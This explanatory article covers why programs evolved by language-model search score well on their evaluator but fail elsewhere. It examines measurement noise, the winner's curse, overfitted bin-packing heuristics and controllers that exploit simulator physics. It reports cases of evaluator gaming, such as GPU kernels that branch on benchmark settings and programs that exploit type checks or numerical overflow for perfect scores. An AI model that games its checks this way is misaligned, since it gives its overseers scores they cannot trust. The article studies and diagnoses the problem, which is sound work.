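# Simulator exploitation in program search by language models: why evolved programs win on the evaluator and fail elsewhere

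## How program search works and three ways a score can mislead

Program search writes software automatically by having a large language model propose programs, scoring each one with ordinary code, and returning the best to the model to build on. Researchers have used it to find mathematical constructions, rules for packing and scheduling, controllers for simulated robots, and faster code for graphics processors (GPUs). Because no person has to judge the candidates, a search can work through thousands or even millions of them, and its outcome depends entirely on the score. Simulator exploitation occurs when a program wins because of something peculiar to the scoring, such as a lucky measurement, the particular test cases or a defect in the simulator, and does no better than the old program anywhere else.

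### One round of the loop

The *evaluator* is the code that runs a candidate program and returns its score. It can contain a simulator, a dataset, a checker or a timer. An *instance* is one test case, such as a packing problem or a simulated episode. The evaluator scores the program on each instance and combines the results, often by taking the mean, into the *search score*. The search uses this score to select which programs to keep.

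*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) sets out one round of program search in six lines of code. A controller draws a parent program from a store of earlier programs, along with a few others as inspiration, and builds a prompt from their source code and scores. In the paper's example, the program trains an image classifier, and the prompt contains an earlier version with an accuracy of 0.796, the current version with 0.862, and a request for a new idea. The model responds with edits, each consisting of a passage to find in the current code and its replacement. The controller applies the edits, the evaluator runs the result, and the new program goes into the store with its score.

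That store is the *archive*. The *retention rule* decides which programs enter the archive, how long they stay and which of them become parents. Under some rules, a program with a lucky score can remain a parent for the rest of the search. Other searches have no archive and keep only the *incumbent*, the best-scoring program so far, until a candidate scores higher. The *baseline program* is the human-written or starting program against which a study measures its gains.

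### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

In 2022, Lehman and colleagues coupled a language model with automatic scoring to search for code that builds simulated two-dimensional robots, but most current work descends from two later systems. Google DeepMind (2023) announced one of them, FunSearch, in December 2023. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, by Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, describes how FunSearch evolves one short function inside a fixed skeleton of code. Each prompt contains two earlier versions of the function, sorted by score and labelled version 0 and version 1, and ends with the empty header of version 2 for the model to complete. The prompt therefore gives the model only their ranking, not their actual scores. The published results took about a million samples from the model.

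FunSearch used simple evaluators. The cap set problem is to find the largest collection of vectors with entries 0, 1 and 2 in which no three sum to zero (modulo 3). The evaluator checked that property and returned the size of the collection. In eight dimensions, the best known set had 496 vectors, and FunSearch found one with 512, though only 4 of 140 runs reached that size. In online bin packing, a rule must place each item in a bin before the later items arrive, and the evaluator counted the bins used over a set of generated problems.

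AlphaEvolve followed in May 2025. It can rewrite whole files of several hundred lines, and it needs thousands of samples where FunSearch used millions. Novikov and colleagues scored its programs on the number of multiplications needed to multiply two matrices, on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, and on four engineering tasks inside Google: assigning jobs to machines in data centres, dividing up the work of a matrix-multiplication routine, simplifying an arithmetic circuit on a chip, and speeding up compiled code for the attention step of a language model. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the same arrangement, in which a generator and an evaluator act on a population of programs and the user typically supplies the evaluator. It also lists open-source systems that followed AlphaEvolve, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve.

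A score can mislead much more on some of these tasks than on others. Anyone can check whether a set of 512 vectors has the cap-set property, and the 136 runs that failed to find the set don't affect its validity. A scheduling rule's value, however, depends on jobs that have yet to arrive. AlphaEvolve's rule got its search score from a simulator of Google's data centres, which replayed historical snapshots of workloads. Novikov and colleagues then tested the rule on recent workloads outside the search data, and measured it again across the real machines after rollout. By the company's own figures, the rule recovers on average 0.7% of total computing resources, which would otherwise go unused. Both tests gave *held-out scores*, which are scores taken after the search ends on conditions that played no part in it. An evolved program's gain over the baseline program *transfers* when it persists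 under held-out conditions, as the scheduling rule's gain did.

### Selection supplies the pressure

In reinforcement learning, a reward changes the model's weights. Program search usually leaves the weights alone, and only the programs in the collection and, with them, the prompts change from round to round. FunSearch, for example, used a pre-trained code model with no fine-tuning on its problems. Novikov and colleagues mention an exception, a variant by Surina and colleagues that keeps training the model during the search.

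So an evaluator exploit can arise without any bad motive. Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs without considering how the evaluator works, and one contains a mistake that makes the evaluator return an enormous score. The retention rule keeps that program. The next prompt presents it as the best example so far, and a model trying to improve it will probably leave the mistake in place. A random program generator would eventually produce the same result, only more slowly.

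Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, ran a loop of this kind on GPU programs, with frozen models and a single incumbent. No prompt asked for gaming and the models never saw the held-out measurements, yet winning programs repeatedly contained branches that tested for the benchmark's own settings. Gallego concludes that selection pressure alone produces this behaviour, without intent. That conclusion is slightly stronger than the experiment supports, because the loop showed the models their results on each scored configuration, and one model's written explanation refers to "the benchmark case". Selection was therefore acting on proposals that already leaned towards the benchmark. The experiment does support well the weaker claim that gaming can arise without anyone asking for it.

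*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tests the effect of selection more cleanly, because one of its searches involves no evolution. The model writes a batch of programs independently, with no feedback, and the one with the best validation score wins. The task was to design agent scaffolds, which are programs that arrange several model calls to answer a question. The winner from the independent batch lost more than 10% in accuracy between the validation and test questions, and so did the winners from two evolutionary systems. Harder test questions probably explain part of the fall, since a hand-designed majority vote also lost about 5%. The rest is consistent with choosing the highest of many unreliable scores, which can produce a fall even when no program exploits the evaluator.

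### Noise, instances and exploits

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, list what a best score can reflect: new algorithmic structure, new settings for an old algorithm, a recombination of ideas that the model already had, or overfitting to the evaluator. The last item lumps together faults that call for different tests, and a little notation helps to separate them. For one program, let S be its search score, A the average score it would get over many repeat runs on the same instances, B its average on fresh instances under the same evaluator, and Q its true quality at the task in the same units. Then

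S − Q = (S − A) + (A − B) + (B − Q).

S − A is measurement noise. A − B is instance overfitting, together with any luck in which instances the evaluator happened to contain. B − Q is what evaluator exploits add. (A simulator can also be wrong by the same amount for every program, but that error cancels in a comparison with the baseline program.)

Noise can make a program look faster than it is. Suppose a search for a faster routine to sort log files uses an evaluator that times each candidate once. One candidate happens to run while the machine is otherwise idle and measures 9% faster than the baseline program. The lead disappears over ten repeat runs that alternate with runs of the baseline.

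*Instance overfitting* means that a program really does the task on the scored instances, but relies on features that other instances lack. For example, an evaluator might score route planners for delivery vans on 20 city maps that all have the depot near the centre. The winning program saves time by sending every van outwards from the middle of the map. Its routes are valid and short, and repeat runs reproduce the score exactly. Only tests on new maps, with the depot at the edge of town, show that the program is worse than the old planner.

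Pelleriti and colleagues took programs that had evolved on the public tests of programming contests and scored them again on the private tests. On one problem, the public score of ShinkaEvolve's program rose during the search, but its private result fell by 1,610 rating points. OpenEvolve gained 1,606 points on the private tests for the same problem. A higher public score therefore did not show whether the private result had improved.

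An *evaluator exploit* is a program that raises its score through a defect in the evaluator or a rule the evaluator doesn't check, without doing the task better. For example, in a search for programs that draw up exam timetables, the checker might count clashes between exams but not check that every exam is included. A program could then get a perfect score by leaving out the twelve exams that are hardest to schedule. It would score perfectly again on repeat runs and at new schools, because the same checker would be used each time. Detecting the exploit requires a different evaluator, in this case one that compares the timetable with the list of exams.

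AlphaEvolve's users have run into exploits too. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) note in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* that the system cannot modify the evaluation function, which rules out the most direct way to get a false score. Candidates could still get a high score by returning an object of an unexpected type. Bäuerle and colleagues class this as "meaningless progress", along with small gains due to chance. The two may be hard to tell apart for someone watching the best score rise, but a repeat run removes the chance gain and not the exploit.

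The three problems sometimes overlap. If an evaluator fixes its random seed, repeat runs return the same score, so the noise becomes a property of the instance and only new seeds will reveal it. A defect in a checker may also affect only some instances, in which case new instances can expose the exploit after all.

### The winner's curse in numbers

Noise does little harm to the score of a single program, since it lowers the score as often as it raises it. But the best of many noisy scores tends to overstate the true quality of the program that got it, an effect called the *winner's curse*.

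Suppose 50 programs are equally good, and each score carries independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 3 points. The largest of 50 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.25 on average, so the best score will be about 2.25 × 3, or 6.7 points, above the program's true quality. With 1,000 programs, the factor rises to 3.24 and the overstatement to about 9.7 points, even though the winning program is no better than the others.

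The factor grows slowly with the number of candidates. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives 1.03 for 4 candidates and 1.77 for 16. Noise affects the overstatement more than the number of candidates does. Cutting the candidates from 1,000 to 50 removes less than a third of the overstatement, while averaging four independent runs of every candidate halves both the noise and the overstatement. A realistic noise level depends on the number of test items. A program that passes half of all possible items has a standard error of 3 percentage points on about 280 items and 12.5 points on 16.

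Real candidates differ in quality, and Hu and Tang give the general formula for this case. Let s be the standard deviation of the true qualities, e the standard deviation of the noise, and κ the factor above (2.25 for 50 candidates). On average, the winner's score exceeds the mean of all candidates by κ√(s² + e²), and the share s²/(s² + e²) of that lead is real. With 50 candidates and s and e both at 3 points, the lead is 9.5 points, of which half, about 4.8 points, is real and the rest is luck. An inflated score therefore doesn't prove that a program is worthless, because the program may still be a real improvement, though a smaller one than its score suggests.

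The calculation assumes independent noise, but the noise is not independent when programs descend from one parent and are scored on the same instances. An easy batch of instances raises all their scores without favouring any of them. In Hu and Tang's runs, only 44% to 60% of the noise variance in a measured gain was specific to the individual candidate, so 6.7 points is on the high side for a search among closely related programs.

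Their experiments also measured the effect in a working loop. Language models rewrote their own task instructions, and the loop kept whatever scored better. This is not quite program search, but the selection works the same way. The final score exceeded accuracy on separate held-out items by 13 to 20 points when the loop selected on 16 test items, and by 1 to 5 points when it selected on 256. The loop used the same items in every round, so the excess reflects adaptation to those items as well as luck. There are theoretical bounds on how large this excess can become.

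It is easy to correct a single winner's score for noise by running the program again. The new score played no part in choosing the program, so its error averages zero, although any one rerun can still miss by 3 points or so. But if someone reruns the top ten programs and reports the best of the ten new scores, the winner's curse returns in a milder form, because the new scores have now been used to choose.

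### Measuring transfer

A drop from search score to held-out score is hard to interpret because the held-out conditions may be harder. A better test compares the evolved program's gain over the baseline program in the search with its gain over the same baseline on held-out conditions. If the baseline scores 60 in the search and 50 on held-out instances, an evolved program that scores 70 in the search and 60 on held-out instances has dropped ten points, but its whole gain over the baseline transfers. If the evolved program scored 50 on the held-out instances instead, none of its gain would transfer.

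Gallego reports the scored and held-out results as ratios, which suit measurements of speed. Differences in points work better for accuracies, but a report needs both results in either case. One evolved GPU program ran 8.14 times as fast as its starting program on the scored configurations and 0.90 times as fast on the held-out one, so anyone who installed it for general use would have lost speed. For the matrix-multiplication routine, Novikov and colleagues set aside half of the input shapes for testing, which is good practice, but they give one average speedup of 23% across all kernels, so readers cannot tell whether the gain was smaller on the shapes the search had not used.

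A failed transfer is not enough to identify its cause. In another of Gallego's cases, a program gained 1.26 times in the search and 1.00 times on the held-out configuration, where the old and new programs both ran at 97% of what the hardware allows, which left almost no room for a gain. Held-out conditions also have to match the intended use. AlphaEvolve's attention code was tuned to one configuration of one heavily used model, and a slowdown on other configurations would not matter as long as the code runs only on that one.

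## Bin-packing heuristics evolved on one distribution of item sizes

Online bin packing shows instance overfitting with little interference from other causes. The packing rules are deterministic, so a repeat run returns the same score, and the evaluator does little except count bins, so there is little to exploit. If a rule wins in the search but fails elsewhere, it has almost certainly overfitted to the search instances.

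A rule must place each item in a bin as it arrives and can't move it later. It can always open a new bin, but the aim is to use as few as possible. Researchers usually compare the result with a lower bound, the total size of the items divided by the capacity of a bin. If the items add up to 40,000 units and a bin holds 100, no packing can use fewer than 400 bins, and a rule that uses 416 has 4% excess bins. Even the best possible packing may need more bins than the lower bound, but the bound is the same for every rule, so comparisons between rules are fair.

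The usual baselines are two hand-written rules from the early 1970s. First-Fit puts an item into the earliest-opened bin that has room for it, while Best-Fit uses the fullest bin that has room. If an item of size 40 arrives when the first bin has 70 units left and the second has 43, First-Fit uses the first bin and Best-Fit uses the second. Neither rule contains constants, so multiplying every item size and bin capacity by 1,000 does not change the packing.

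### What FunSearch and EoH evolved

In FunSearch's version of the task, the evolving function takes the size of the item and the room left in each bin, and returns a score for each bin. Fixed code then puts the item into the bin with the highest score. Best-Fit can be written in this form as one line (item size minus room left), and the language model can replace that line with any formula.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues evolved rules for two kinds of data. For the first, they generated 20 training instances with the same settings as the first bin-packing set in the OR-Library, a public collection of test problems. Item sizes in that set are spread evenly between 20 and 100. For the second, they drew item sizes from a Weibull distribution, which resembles many real scheduling problems more closely. A later system, Evolution of Heuristics (EoH, 2024), also used Weibull instances for training.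 In EoH, a language model writes a short description of each rule as well as its code, and the search evolves both.

Both projects claimed to beat First-Fit and Best-Fit on unseen instances, and EoH claimed to beat FunSearch on most test sets with a fraction of the computation. The tests were small. EoH used 30 instances, five for each of six combinations of capacity and number of items, with all item sizes drawn from one Weibull distribution.

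The evolved rules outperform Best-Fit on new instances, including longer ones, provided that the item sizes come from the same distribution. *Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) reports results for four OR-Library sets that differ only in the number of items. Best-Fit has 5.81%, 6.06%, 5.37% and 4.94% excess bins on them, while a FunSearch rule labelled FS1 in the paper has 5.30%, 4.19%, 3.11% and 2.47%. On Weibull instances with 10,000 items, Best-Fit has 4.00% excess bins, the EoH rule 0.56%, and FSW, the FunSearch rule for Weibull data, 0.37%.

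On the Weibull data, FSW's excess is 3.66% with 1,000 items, 0.69% with 5,000 and 0.37% with 10,000. Multiplying each percentage by the number of items gives nearly the same product, so FSW's number of surplus bins hardly changes as the stream gets longer, while Best-Fit's grows. FSW apparently leaves a fixed number of bins part-filled and packs the rest almost perfectly, which helps only on long streams.

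### The FS1 rule, read from its code

FS1 is short enough to follow by hand and scores each bin only by the gap the item would leave in it. Gaps under 3 units score 4, a gap of 3 scores 3, gaps of 4 or 5 score 2, and gaps of 6 or 7 score 1. The score drops to 0.9 for gaps of 8 or 9, then rises slowly, through 0.95 for gaps of 10 to 12, to 0.99 for all gaps beyond about 20. FS1 therefore puts the item in a tight-fitting bin if there is one, and otherwise in a bin with plenty of room to avoid leaving a medium-sized gap.

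The rest of this reading is inferred from the code, not measured. Suppose an item of 40 arrives and two open bins have 49 and 70 units left. Best-Fit would use the first and leave a gap of 9. FS1 scores the two bins 0.9 and 0.99, so it uses the second and leaves 30. This makes sense on the training data, where no item is smaller than 20, because nothing could fit into the 9 units but another item might fit into the 30. The last threshold is almost exactly the size at which a gap becomes useful again. If the stream had many items of 5 or 8 units, there would be no reason to avoid a gap of 9.

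The thresholds are also absolute numbers of units, which suits small bins. In the public dataset Scholl-Hard, bins hold 100,000 units and an item rarely leaves a gap of 20 units or less, so nearly every gap falls in the last branch and nearly every bin scores 0.99. If the surrounding code breaks ties by choosing the earliest bin, as the standard array function does, FS1 is effectively First-Fit.

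Suppose an item of size 30,000 arrives when two bins are open, the first opened with 52,000 units left and the second with 32,000. Best-Fit puts the item in the second bin. FS1 scores both bins 0.99 and uses the first. Shrinking everything in proportion, to bins that hold 150, changes the units but not the packing problem. The item is now 45 and the bins have 78 and 48 units left. The item would leave a gap of 3 units in the second bin, so FS1 gives that bin a score of 3 and chooses it, as Best-Fit does.

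If this reading is right, FS1 behaves much like First-Fit on large bins, so it loses its advantage there but still packs reasonably well. The match with First-Fit may not be exact, because Sim and colleagues name Best-Fit, First-Fit and one evolved rule other than FS1 as joint best on Scholl-Hard.

### Ten rules on twelve datasets

The main experiment in *Beyond the Hype* compared five evolved rules with five hand-written ones. Three of the evolved rules (FS1, FS2 and FSW) came from FunSearch. The other two were the EoH rule and EoC, which came from a version of EoH that evolves code without the descriptions. The hand-written rules were Best-Fit, First-Fit and three weaker ones, such as Worst-Fit, which uses the emptiest bin. The 12 datasets contained 6,064 instances, with capacities from 50 to 1.5 million. Sim and colleagues left out the OR-Library sets that matched FunSearch's training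 data. They also shuffled the items in datasets taken from offline packing, where a solver has all the items in advance, to remove any helpful order.

They compared the ten rules on three metrics. The first was the average percentage of excess bins. The second, the Falkenauer measure, raises the filled fraction of each bin to a power and averages the results, so a few full bins score higher than many half-full ones. The third was the share of instances on which a rule used the fewest bins, counting ties as wins. The first two metrics gave the same pattern.

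Best-Fit ranked first on excess bins and had the best average on all but two datasets. FS1 ranked second but was not the outright winner on any dataset. EoC ranked fourth and did best on the one Weibull dataset. FS2 won on one dataset, with capacities of 100 to 150, but finished in the lower half overall. On the median dataset, Best-Fit won or tied on 92% of instances, EoC on 50% and First-Fit on 18%.

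FSW had the highest percentage of excess bins of the ten heuristics on every dataset. On average, it used 113% more bins than the lower bound, compared with 5.85% more for Best-Fit. It was last even on the Weibull dataset, which had the same type of distribution as its training data but different parameters. Evolving a heuristic on one Weibull distribution evidently does not ensure that it will work well on another. Part of the problem may be the last line of the code, which subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin before it in the list, so the choice of a bin depends partly on an unrelated neighbour.

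The overall ranking gives each dataset equal weight, so ten instances of Scholl-Hard count as much as 3,840 randomly generated ones. A different mix of datasets would change the averages, but it would be hard to find one that ranked FSW well. Best-Fit also has the most wins.

Tuning the constants in the evolved rules did little to improve them. Sim and colleagues used irace, a standard parameter-tuning tool, to test 5,000 settings for each rule except EoC. EoC has only two constants, so they tried every combination and found nothing better. Over the whole benchmark, tuning improved FS2 and FSW by less than 1% and made FS1 and the EoH rule slightly worse. They suggest that these rules are so specialised that no amount of tuning can help.

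That conclusion goes too far, because the tuning used only five instances per rule, all from the distribution on which the rule had evolved. Tuning on varied data might have done better. Tuning made FS1 worse even on the distribution where it had evolved. On the fourth OR-Library set, the tuned version had 5.16% excess bins, slightly more than Best-Fit, while the original had 2.47%. Either the tuner overfitted its five instances or it never found constants as good as the evolved ones. In both cases, FS1's performance depends much more on its exact constants than the small change in its benchmark average suggests.

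In the last experiment, Sim and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to search, for each of the ten rules, for 100 instances on which that rule alone used the fewest bins. The algorithm drew item sizes between 20 and 100 and then rearranged their order. It found no such instance for Next-Fit, which keeps only one bin open at a time, and 100 for each of the others. Sim and colleagues described these 900 instances by ten statistical features and projected them onto a plane. The instances won by hand-written rules mostly lay apart from those won by evolved rules, although FS1's lay among Best-Fit's. The instances won by rules evolved on Weibull data also lay in different areas from those won by rules evolved on OR-Library data.

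They also ran each rule on the 800 instances that belonged to the others. FS2 came within 1% of the winning number of bins on 28% of them, FS1 on 20% and Best-Fit on 12%. On the independent datasets the order reversed, with Best-Fit at 40%, FS1 at 30% and FS2 at 27%. This is probably because all 900 instances used the item sizes on which FS1 and FS2 had evolved. Those two rules still work fairly well when items arrive in an unfavorable order, but not when the item sizes change.

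### RAISE and the search for hard instances

Liu, Figalli and colleagues (2026), in *RAISE*, repeated the comparison with newly evolved rules and then tried to repair the fault. They trained each main competitor on five Weibull instances, each with 5,000 items and a bin capacity of 200. They tested on 60 datasets of five instances each, one dataset for each combination of five other families of item sizes, three numbers of items and four capacities. The table gives the percentage of excess bins, which they call waste, for 5,000 items and a capacity of 200.

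| Rule | Uniform | Normal | Lognormal | Exponential | Triangular | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-Fit | 1.717 | 2.803 | 1.914 | 0.300 | 3.006 | 1.948 |
| EoH | 5.182 | 6.308 | 1.321 | 5.303 | 5.765 | 4.776 |
| RAISE, radius 0.002 | 1.954 | 2.914 | 1.253 | 0.314 | 1.919 | 1.671 |
| RAISE, radius 0.005 | 2.785 | 3.402 | 1.011 | 0.273 | 2.636 | 2.021 |

EoH's rule wasted about two and a half times as much as Best-Fit on average. But it beat Best-Fit on lognormal items, so its gain did transfer to one family that was not in its training data. Two other evolutionary systems in the study, ReEvo and PartEvo, did even better on lognormal items but also did worse than Best-Fit on average.

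The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, saying that existing methods "degrade by up to 19× under distribution shift". The only 19-fold figure in the results compares two methods on one distribution. On exponential items, EoH's rule wasted 5.303%, which is 19.4 times the 0.273% wasted by the RAISE rule with radius 0.005. The abstract's wording suggests instead that a rule wastes 19 times as much on new data as on its training data. The paper tabulates no results on Weibull items, so a reader can't work out how far any rule fell from its training performance. EoH's rule still failed on exponential items, where Best-Fit wasted only 0.300%.

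RAISE changes the aim of the search. An ordinary search looks for the rule with the best average on the training set S. RAISE looks for the rule whose worst result is best, over all instances close to the training set:

h* = arg max over h of [ min over s′ in B(S) of eval(h, s′) ].

Here h is a rule, eval is its score (higher is better) and B(S) contains every instance within a radius ε of some training instance. The distance between two instances is the average absolute difference between their descriptions. When ε is zero, B(S) contains only the training instances. A larger ε admits instances that differ more from the training instances and favours more cautious rules.

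No one can check every instance in B(S), so RAISE approximates the minimum by alternating between two searches:

1. A language model writes and modifies rules, as in EoH. The evaluator scores them on the current set of instances, and the ten best survive.
2. After every five generations, a second search looks for an instance on which the current best rule does badly. This search makes no calls to the language model. Each candidate is a list of 18 numbers that blends nine basic shapes of distribution, such as mostly small items, mostly large items or two separate humps, and can change the number of items by up to 10%.
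3. If a blend lies farther than ε from the nearest training instance, RAISE pulls it back to the boundary. It then draws an instance from the blend and runs the best rule on it. Eight candidates evolve in this way for four generations.
4. The hardest instance joins the set, and the evaluator re-scores all ten surviving rules on the enlarged set. A rule that led on the original five instances can now lose its place.

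RAISE's formula scores a rule by its worst result, but in practice RAISE ranks rules by their mean score over the enlarged set. Liu and colleagues explain that using the minimum made selection unstable, because a single outlying instance could decide it. Suppose one rule wastes 2% on fourteen instances and 12% on the fifteenth, and another wastes 3% on all fifteen. RAISE would rank the first higher because its mean waste is lower (about 2.7%), whereas the formula would rank the second higher because its worst case is better. In effect, RAISE trains for average performance on a wider and harder set of examples.

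Searching for hard instances reduced the average waste over all sizes and capacities from 3.60% to 1.95%. The contribution of the radius is less clear. One version without the distance limit wasted 2.01%, only slightly more than the full system, and another wasted 5.96%, but the paper's discussion describes both as removing the projection onto the boundary.

RAISE's advantage over Best-Fit is modest. The 1.671% in the table comes from the best of four radii that Liu and colleagues compared on the test sets themselves, so it may be slightly optimistic. The other three radii gave 1.930%, 2.021% and 2.859%, against Best-Fit's 1.948%. At the best radius, RAISE lost narrowly to Best-Fit on uniform, normal and exponential items and won on lognormal and triangular ones. At that radius it also beat Best-Fit in all eight combinations with 5,000 or more items but lost in three of the four with 1,000.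 Averaged over all twelve, its waste was 1.95% and Best-Fit's was 2.10%.

The winning rule is robust because it measures gaps almost entirely as fractions of the room in the bin, so a change of units would barely affect it, and because one of its main terms favours the fullest bins, as Best-Fit does.

### Several rules in place of one

Another remedy is to evolve a set of rules instead of a single rule. *EoH-S* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) evolves ten rules that complement each other. The set's score on an instance is the score of its best rule for that instance, and the search minimises the average of these scores. At the end of each generation, EoH-S selects the rule with the best average score, then repeatedly adds the rule that most improves the set. A rule that is poor on average can survive if it does well on a few instances where the others do badly.

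On Weibull instances with 10,000 items and bins of capacity 200, EoH-S's set of ten rules had 0.14% excess bins and Best-Fit had 1.54%. That comparison favors the set, because each instance is scored by whichever of the ten rules turned out best. Someone packing real items can't choose a rule this way, since each item has to go into a bin immediately. Adding any rule to the set can also never worsen its score. A fairer comparison is with the ten best rules from FunSearch, which had 1.23% when scored the same way. EoH-S's gain from choosing complementary rules is therefore large on this data, but on four of five datasets from a public packing library, it improved on the ten best EoH rules by 0.3 percentage points or less.

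In the same experiments, the published FunSearch rule for Weibull data used 25.1% excess bins on Weibull instances with 200 to 500 items and a variety of shapes and scales, compared with 6.3% for Best-Fit. With 10,000 items and bins of capacity 200, it beat Best-Fit by 1.20% to 1.54%. This fits the idea that the rule needs a long stream to make up for a fixed number of extra bins, although the shorter instances also differed in shape. Liu, Liu and colleagues then ran FunSearch again on 128 varied instances. The new rules no longer failed on the short streams, but they had little advantage over Best-Fit, finishing within about 0.1 percentage points of it on every group of instances.

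Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Driven Instance-Specific Heuristic Generation and Selection*, also found, on a larger scale, that a single EoH rule performed almost exactly as well as Best-Fit over 94,500 varied instances. Their system, InstSpecHH, divides bin packing into 4,500 subclasses by instance features and evolves a separate rule for each. A language model matches each new instance to a subclass and uses that subclass's rule. They report that this reduces the average gap to the lower bound by 6.06% compared with a single rule for the whole problem.

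This kind of selection provides a way to choose the rule before packing starts, which EoH-S does not. However, one ordinary EoH run with 800 model queries took nearly three hours, so 4,500 such runs in sequence would take about a year and a half. The selector also needs to know the instance's features, and in online packing, any feature that describes future items must be forecast. A bad forecast can make the selector choose the wrong specialist.

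### When a specialist is good enough

Defenders of the early results can reply that the heuristics didn't need to be general. A warehouse that ships the same range of products every day needs a rule for those products, and it doesn't matter how the rule would handle bins of 100,000 units. Sim and colleagues accept that specialized heuristics have a place, and their own results support the reply. On data like those each heuristic was evolved on, FS1 halves Best-Fit's excess for the longest OR-Library instances, and FSW cuts it by nine-tenths for the longest Weibull instances.

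Specialists can also cover a range of problem sizes. *Generalizable Heuristic Generation Through LLMs with Meta-Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes MoH, a system that evolves the search procedure itself on several tasks at once. Over fifteen combinations of capacity and number of items, all with Weibull item sizes, MoH's rules averaged 0.453% excess bins and Best-Fit averaged 1.607%. MoH's figure comes from the best rules of three runs, and MoH can search again for each new problem size, so the figure doesn't describe one fixed program. When Liu, Figalli and colleagues tested a published MoH rule on the five other families, it wasted 3.856%, about twice as much as Best-Fit.

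*Beyond the Hype* objected mainly to the cost, citing an estimate of $800 to $1,400 for one FunSearch experiment. That objection is weaker now, since the *RAISE* paper puts the model fees for a 1,000-call EoH run at about $1.78. At that price, a firm could afford a new rule whenever its products changed. The difficulty is noticing that they have changed, and limiting the loss until someone does.

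FSW beats Best-Fit by 3.6 percentage points on 10,000 items from its training distribution, but does worse than Best-Fit by an average of 107 points on the twelve benchmark datasets. If those figures were typical, FSW would be worth using only where fewer than about one workload in thirty departed from the training distribution. FS1 is much less risky because its results stay close to Best-Fit's on unfamiliar data.

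In bin packing, users can guard against an evolved rule's failure with little extra computation. While the rule packs the real items, its user can simulate Best-Fit on the same stream, compare the bin counts and switch if the evolved rule falls behind. An early deficit may not justify switching, however. If FSW's surplus bins accumulate early, it will trail Best-Fit for the first several hundred items even on the data it was made for.

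## Control programs selected on simulated episodes

A control program reads the state of a machine many times a second and chooses the next action, such as which engine to fire or how hard to turn a joint. Its evaluator has to supply a simulated machine as well as a score, so there is far more to exploit than in a program that counts bins. The evaluator runs the control program for a number of *episodes*, each of which goes from a starting state until the task ends or time runs out. The simulator gives a reward at every step, and the search score of program p is the average total over K episodes:

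f(p) = (1/K) × [total reward in episode 1 + … + total reward in episode K].

K is often small. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code Evolution for Control*, use ten episodes per program.

Suppose the program has to land a simulated spacecraft. A random seed sets the shape of the ground and the craft's initial push. If every candidate faces the same ten seeds, the winner can fit those ten landings. This is instance overfitting, and testing on new seeds will reveal it. The winner can also fit the simulator's physical parameters. A rule that brakes at a certain height may work for the simulated gravity and engine power but brake too late on a heavier craft. New seeds leave gravity and mass unchanged, so revealing this problem requires tests that vary those parameters.

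The program can also fit numerical errors, which arise because the simulator computes motion in small time steps. This is an evaluator exploit, and changing the seeds, the mass or the gravity often does not reveal it. Detecting it requires testing the program with a different time step, in a different simulator or on a real machine.

### How a simulator can create energy

The simplest way to compute motion is explicit Euler integration. It takes the position and velocity at the start of a time step and assumes that both keep changing at their current rates until the end of it. For a mass on a spring that oscillates at angular frequency ω, with position x, velocity v and time step dt, one step gives

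x′ = x + v·dt

v′ = v − ω²·x·dt.

The energy per unit of mass is E = ½(v² + ω²x²). Putting the new values into this formula produces two terms in x·v that cancel, which leaves

E′ = E × [1 + (ω·dt)²].

A real spring without friction would keep its energy constant, but the simulated one gains energy at every step. With ω = 5 radians per second and dt = 0.02 seconds, the gain is 1% per step. After 500 steps, or ten simulated seconds, the energy has grown by a factor of 1.01⁵⁰⁰, about 145, and the swings are 12 times as wide.

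A program can benefit from energy the simulator wrongly adds, even if nothing in its code refers to that error. If the evaluator rewards distance travelled, a program that swings a springy limb and pushes off the ground with it gets some of its energy from the simulator. It will outscore a program whose motors supply all the energy, and the retention rule will keep it.

Fast movements gain the most energy. If ω doubles to 10, the energy grows by 4% per step, or by a factor of about 330 million over the same ten seconds. A smaller time step reduces the growth. With ω back at 5 and dt halved to 0.01, the factor over ten seconds falls from 145 to 12. A quick check is therefore to rerun the winning program at half the time step, while it still chooses its actions at the original rate. A sound controller should score about the same, while one that depends on the error should lose much of its advantage.

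Better integration methods largely avoid this error. Semi-implicit Euler updates the velocity first, then uses the new velocity to update the position. For the same spring, the energy then fluctuates by about 5% either way but doesn't grow. *Synthesizing Interpretable Control Policies through Large Language Model Guided Search* (Bosio and Mueller, 2024) used this method, with a 15-millisecond time step, to simulate a pendulum in an early search modelled on FunSearch. The pendulum's motor is too weak to lift it directly, so the program must swing it back and forth to build up energy. The paper's equations imply that explicit Euler with the same time step would have cancelled about three-quarters of the damping on small swings, making the task easier in the simulator than on a real pendulum.

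Accurate physics does not make up for a loosely specified reward, however. Bosio and Mueller's reward function gives the program credit at every step for having the pendulum near upright, and a common result was a program that spun the pendulum continuously. By their formula, steady spinning scores about 0.66 per step before the small penalty for using the motor, compared with about 2 for balancing upright.

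### Evolved creatures and the reality gap

Researchers met such exploits long before language models wrote the candidate programs. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from people who evolved simulated creatures, circuits and programs. In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved creatures made of connected blocks and rewarded them for swimming. His simulator used a simple Euler method, and some creatures reached impossible speeds by rapidly twitching small body parts, as the formula above would predict. Creatures evolved for jumping knocked two corners of their own bodies together, which triggered a collision error that threw them into the air.

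In a later experiment with soft robots, the design of a creature's body affected the size of the error. The simulator set its time step by the number of cells in the body, and fewer cells meant a longer step. Evolution reduced the bodies to a few cells. During the long steps, the lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision, and the force that pushed them back out made the creature vibrate across the floor. The researchers had to increase the damping at ground contact, set a minimum body size and change the calculation of the time step.

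New test cases would not have exposed all of these faults. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier, and his evaluator penalised large forces. Some programs produced a force so large that the number overflowed and became zero, which earned a perfect score. These programs also scored perfectly on heavy bombers, because the force overflowed there too.

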